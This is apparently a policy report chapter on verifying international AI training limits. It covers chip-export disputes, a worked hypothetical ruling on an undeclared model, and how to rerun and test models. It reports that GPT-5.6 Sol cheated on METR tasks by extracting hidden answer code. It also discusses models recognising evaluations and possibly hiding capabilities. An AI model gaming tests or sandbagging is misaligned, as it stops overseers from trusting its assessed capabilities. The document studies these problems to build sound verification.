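In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100 chips, which American rules barred from sale to China. The official also accused the company of trying to get round the rules through shell companies in South-East Asia. The official spoke anonymously and published no proof. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market.

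Both statements could be true, because a company can have access to one kind of chip, perhaps by renting it abroad, and train a particular model on another. Nvidia had commercial reasons to deny that its chips were reaching China illegally, and the official had political reasons to say that they were. An outsider could not tell whom to believe, because the official had not said what the claim was based on.

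The dispute over which chips DeepSeek used would matter less under a computing limit than under export controls. The H800 has slower connections between chips than the H100 but performs about as many of the operations that count in AI training. An inspector applying MIRI's limit would need to know how many chips ran and for how long, which a secret report that the chips were H100s would not show. By the published estimate, DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ operations whichever chips trained it.

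### Washington, Beijing and the missing judge

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026). Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a designation has little effect on a developer. If a later law limited the training of designated models, a developer might have to contest a designation without knowing how officials had reached it.

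China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it. The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts, but its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise its work on the evidence. Their restraint resembles Blix's in Iraq, and it means the panel is not a candidate to rule on whether a trigger for halting training has been met.

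Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The two governments that MIRI would put on its Council are therefore also the most likely to be accused. They have the most to hide from each other, and each would judge the other's companies as well as its own.

Under the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in their dialogue, an American warning about a hidden cluster in China would go straight to the Chinese government, with no judge involved. If Beijing had not known about the cluster, it might shut it down. If the cluster was the government's own, it would learn that the Americans had found it and could start moving the chips.

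## A worked ruling that an AI training trigger has been met

This section uses an invented case. States A and B belong to an agreement that sets a capability threshold for AI models. A model crosses it if, working alone, it breaks into a specified kind of well-defended computer system in at least half its attempts. A developer must declare such a model at once and stop training it. An international body tests models and rules on breaches, and its rulings bind the members.

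In June, State A tells the body in confidence that a developer in State B has an undeclared model above the threshold. A's source is an employee of the developer who saw the results of an internal test in May.

### Intake and the request for access

A gives its file to an intake office, whose staff take no part in rulings. Before they open it, they agree with A on how the body may use it. The staff may use the file to decide what to ask B for, and a reviewer with a security clearance may read all of it. If anything in it tends to clear B, the office may give the substance, without the source, to the panel of experts that will rule. Any other use needs A's consent.

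The office has the most leverage at this point, because A wants an inspection and the body can still decline the file. The prosecutor in the Lubanga case accepted documents first and asked for wider consent later, when the UN had little reason to hurry. Strict terms may lead A to withhold its file. The office could then accept only a lead, such as the address of a data centre, but it would have nothing to check.

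Staff ask A whether the employee read the test report or only heard about it, and whether any ally that confirms the story got it from the same person. They also have to turn the tip into a question that B can answer. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how governments can turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. Here the claim is that the developer holds an undeclared model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts.

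If the office asked for "the model you tested on 14 May", B's security service would start looking for everyone who knew about that test. So the office asks for a list of every model the developer has saved since January, the logs of its computing jobs, and permission to test any model on the list. The developer compiles the list itself, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The logs help because they have to account for the computing time that a large training run uses.

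In the easy version of the case, B agrees. The list includes a model that the developer never declared, and the body tests it.

### How the tip gets into the finding

Suppose the panel would give any developer of this size a 10% chance of holding such a model, or odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. The tip multiplies them by five. A pass on the body's test multiplies them by twenty, because a model above the threshold passes 80% of the time and a model below it passes 4% of the time.

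| What the panel counts | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The tip | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| One test | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| The tip and one test | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| Two independent tests | 400 to 9 | 98% |

Suppose the agreement requires 90% confidence for a ruling. A panel that has heard the tip can rule against B after a single test. Its written reasons would accurately describe the model, the method and the score, and contain nothing secret. But the test alone supports only 69% confidence, and the rest comes from the tip. The experiments on judges suggest that this can happen even when the panel is honest.

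To catch this, somebody has to work out how strong the test evidence is on its own. The panel could help by publishing its starting probability and the weight of each test before it sees any results. The objection is that these numbers are guesses. A panel that started at 30% would reach about 90% after one test, so the tip could still influence the ruling through the starting figure. The body should therefore set that figure for all developers of a given size before any case arrives.

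Even a panel that hears nothing about the tip may guess that there was one. If the body only ever investigates after a tip, the panel should start at 36% on the strength of the request alone. If the body instead chose developers at random for three requests in four, a panel that did not know which kind of request it had should start at about 16%. But random checks cost money and inconvenience innocent developers.

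A second, independent test helps more than any of this, because it raises the probability to 98% and the panel no longer needs the tip. But the two tests must not share a weakness. If the answers to the first test had leaked into the model's training data, a second test drawn from the same questions would add nothing, and the probability would still be 69% at best.

### Retesting a model and rerunning its work

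Syria could clear away the building at Dair Alzour, and the nuclear agency then had to work with a few particles. An AI model, however, is a file, so the body can test exactly the same object many times, and B can run the same tests itself.

The developer might hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work suggests running evaluations inside secure areas of a chip, using code both sides have approved, and checking that the model's weights (its internal numbers) match those used in training or deployment. It also cautions that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state and that evaluators are not keeping up with what models can do.

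Inspectors can also rerun work. Suppose B logged its chips as answering users' questions throughout April. The body picks a sample of those jobs and repeats them. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), repeated answers from Nvidia chips can match the originals to the last bit if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator has recorded details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and how the chips shared the work. If those conditions are met, a mismatch is strong evidence that the log is false. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check a sample, however large the data centre.

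Training is harder to repeat. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, and that these differences can build up over a training run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that an honest rerun of training would not reproduce the model exactly, so a mismatch would not prove dishonesty.

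A comparison that allows small differences can still work. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeats blocks of a computation and accepts results within a tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes setting both the measure of difference and the largest permitted difference when the original work is recorded. The body should do the same, because a panel that has heard a tip could otherwise reduce the permitted difference until B fails.

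### How firm a capability finding can be

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

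| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

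If an agreement had set its threshold at 24 hours, the developer would be in compliance by the first figure and in breach by the other two. A panel that chose how to count cheating after seeing the scores could justify either ruling, and a tip would lead it to expect one of them. The body therefore needs to set its rule on cheating before it tests. Even with that rule in place, the interval around the 11.3 hours runs from well below 24 to well above it, so an honest panel would have to conclude that nobody had established a breach.

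Models can also often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results do not show that a model notices a test without a prompt, or that it behaves differently when it does.

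The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found reasoning models behave much the same when they state that they are in a test. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

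If models sometimes hide what they can do, a failed test is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold. Suppose hiding cuts the pass rate of models above the threshold from 80% to 40%. A failed test then lowers the panel's probability that the model is above the threshold from 10% to 6.5%, instead of to 2.3%. A panel that had heard the tip would still put the probability at 26% after the same failure. It might keep ordering tests until the model passed one, much as governments that were sure Iraq had banned weapons explained away each empty site.

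OpenAI's ruling on its own model GPT-6 Astra went better. The company's safety rules define a Critical level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security. It classified Astra as Critical 25 days later.

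OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried about contamination, since the test material might have been in the model's training data. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. The later tests did not depend on the material that might have leaked, and this kind of independence takes the panel from 69% to 98%.

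OpenAI had full access to Astra and did not face an unwilling developer, so an international body would probably need longer than 25 days.

### Notice and ruling

A model passes the body's test if it succeeds in at least 40 of 60 attempts. A model just short of the threshold would reach 40 by luck less than once in a hundred tests. The undeclared model succeeds 48 times. Other staff then write a second test, using target systems built after the model finished training, and the model succeeds 45 times.

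The body sends B the scores and the records of every attempt, and gives it 14 days to answer. B objects that in six of the successful attempts in the first test, the testers had restarted the model when it got stuck, so it was not working alone. The panel agrees and leaves those six out, which changes the first score to 42 out of 54, or 78%. B also asks why the body chose it. The intake office declines to answer and does not invent a reason.

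The panel rules that the developer has a model above the threshold and failed to declare it, so the developer must stop training it. The panel bases its reasons on the two tests and the developer's own list of models. It does not say in them that the developer hid the model deliberately, because only the employee's account supports that.

Anthropic received much less information from the US government in June 2026, when the government cited national security and ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days,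 according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

That is the company's account, and officials may have known more than they said. But once Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, it could reply that the flaws the technique revealed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Similarly, B's developer could make its point about the six restarts because it had seen the records.

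### Five ways the case could go wrong

The table sets five design choices against five difficulties.

| | Separate intake office | Consent terms agreed at receipt | Reasons that stand without the tip | Cleared reviewer | Provisional halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses access | Can suggest other sites | May let B see a summary | Limit the ruling to the refusal | Can vouch for the request | Can cover the dispute |
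| The developer deletes or alters the model | Can look for copies | May let the body test a copy that A holds | May prevent any finding on capability | Can compare A's file with the logs | Often comes too late |
| Results are too dangerous or secret to show | Little help | Help if A supplied the test | Are hard to publish in full | Can repeat the test | Little help |
| Time is short | Costs a few days | Save arguments later | Take weeks to assemble | Can approve a halt in a day | Main remedy |
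| A secret favours B | Can spot it | Let the panel learn of it | Do not reveal the problem | Can look for it | Should end early |

**B refuses access**, saying that the data centre also does military work. The panel can rule that B broke its duty to admit inspectors. It cannot find that the model crossed the threshold, because without the tip it has only the 10% and whatever the refusal adds, which may be little if innocent states often refuse too. The main objection to requiring reasons that stand without the tip is that a guilty developer can keep its model while B faces only a ruling about inspections.

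The agreement could remove that advantage by imposing the same halt for a refusal as for a model above the threshold. But an innocent state that refused because it had real military secrets in the building would then face the same halt. It would be better to make access easier to grant. The developer could send a copy of the model to a shared data centre of the kind that Harack and colleagues propose, so that no inspector would need to enter the building. This does not help if B denies that the model exists, but the cleared reviewer can still tell other members that the request had a serious basis, without revealing it.

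**The developer deletes or alters the model.** By the time the inspectors arrive, the model is missing from the list, or the developer has retrained it to fail at breaking into computer systems. Some traces may survive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as time-stamped hashes, short codes that change if the data changes. The developer would later have to show declared work that matches the hashes. A gap would be evidence of undeclared computing, but not of how well a model could break into computer systems.

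A's intelligence service might have stolen a copy. If A consented, the body could test it. If the copy's hash matched one the developer had recorded before the dispute, B could not claim that A had tampered with it. Without such a record, the body would have little more than A's word that the copy is genuine.

The developer may also have used the missing model to train another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that a developer could train a "teacher" model above a computing threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a marketable model below the threshold. If the threshold is based on capability, the body can also test the second model and may find that it has the same ability. If nothing remains to test, the panel can rule only on the undeclared computing.

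The agreement could require developers to keep every large model for a year, which would make deletion itself a breach. A serious objection is that the most dangerous models would then sit in storage, where thieves could steal them.

**The results are too dangerous or too secret to show.** The best proof that a model can break into hardened systems is a working attack on one, but criminals could use the attack if the panel printed it. B's developer can usually see the records, because it already has the model that produced them. Most other members cannot, and would have to rely on a cleared reviewer who repeats the test and confirms the score. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favours replicable tests by third parties, and having the reviewer repeat the test comes close to that.

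Keeping the questions secret until the test is over is reasonable, because a published test can end up in training data. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. Keeping a test secret afterwards is harder to justify. Under Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers may never hear of these assessments. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to learn the results of such evaluations.

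If A offered the body a score from a test like this, the panel should treat it as a lead and build its own test. Otherwise B would have to respond to a score without being able to find out what the model did to get it.

The problem with using a cleared reviewer is that each government grants its own clearances. A will not show its file to someone whom only B has cleared, and B will not trust someone whom only A has cleared. The body could appoint one reviewer from each side, but if they disagreed, the other members would have to choose between two opinions based on secret information.

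**There is too little time.** The employee reports that the developer will start a much larger training run in four days, but two tests, notice and a reply would take weeks. The agreement could let the body order a short halt on a lower standard of proof, for example a 21-day halt if the probability is at least 30%. The tip alone puts the probability at 36%, so it would be enough.

The tip would then serve as evidence, though for a small and temporary measure. OpenAI similarly paused work on Astra after preliminary results, before it was sure. But it took 25 days to reach its finding, so a 21-day halt would have expired first. To extend the halt, the body could require 60% confidence based only on its own evidence, and one passed test would give 69%.

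The objection is that if the panel is right to put the chance at 36%, about 64 of every 100 such halts will stop a developer that has done nothing wrong. A may also have developers who compete with B's and would benefit from a three-week delay even if the tip is false. The body could suspend a state's right to request halts after a false tip, but this would also punish honest mistakes and make A's service more cautious about sending good tips. B would also infer from a sudden halt that somebody talked, which would put the employee in danger.

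**A secret favours B.** Suppose A's file includes a later message in which the same employee explains that the developer's staff gave the model the passwords in the May test. The panel's open reasons could then look complete and still be wrong, as they might have been in the Lubanga case. If the body has the model, the mistake does little harm, because the body's own testers withhold the passwords and the model fails the test. But if the model is gone and the panel is relying on logs and testimony, the message may be B's best defence.

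If A included the message in its file, the intake office can spot it and, under the terms it agreed with A, give the panel the substance. But having a separate office makes an omission harder to detect, because the people who read the file don't hear B's side. The cleared reviewer should therefore read B's reply alongside A's file and ask A directly what it left out.

Secret information can also favour developers. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. If the body cleared B's developer on scores like these, State A could not check the ruling. The panel's reasons for finding no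 breach should also stand without secret information.
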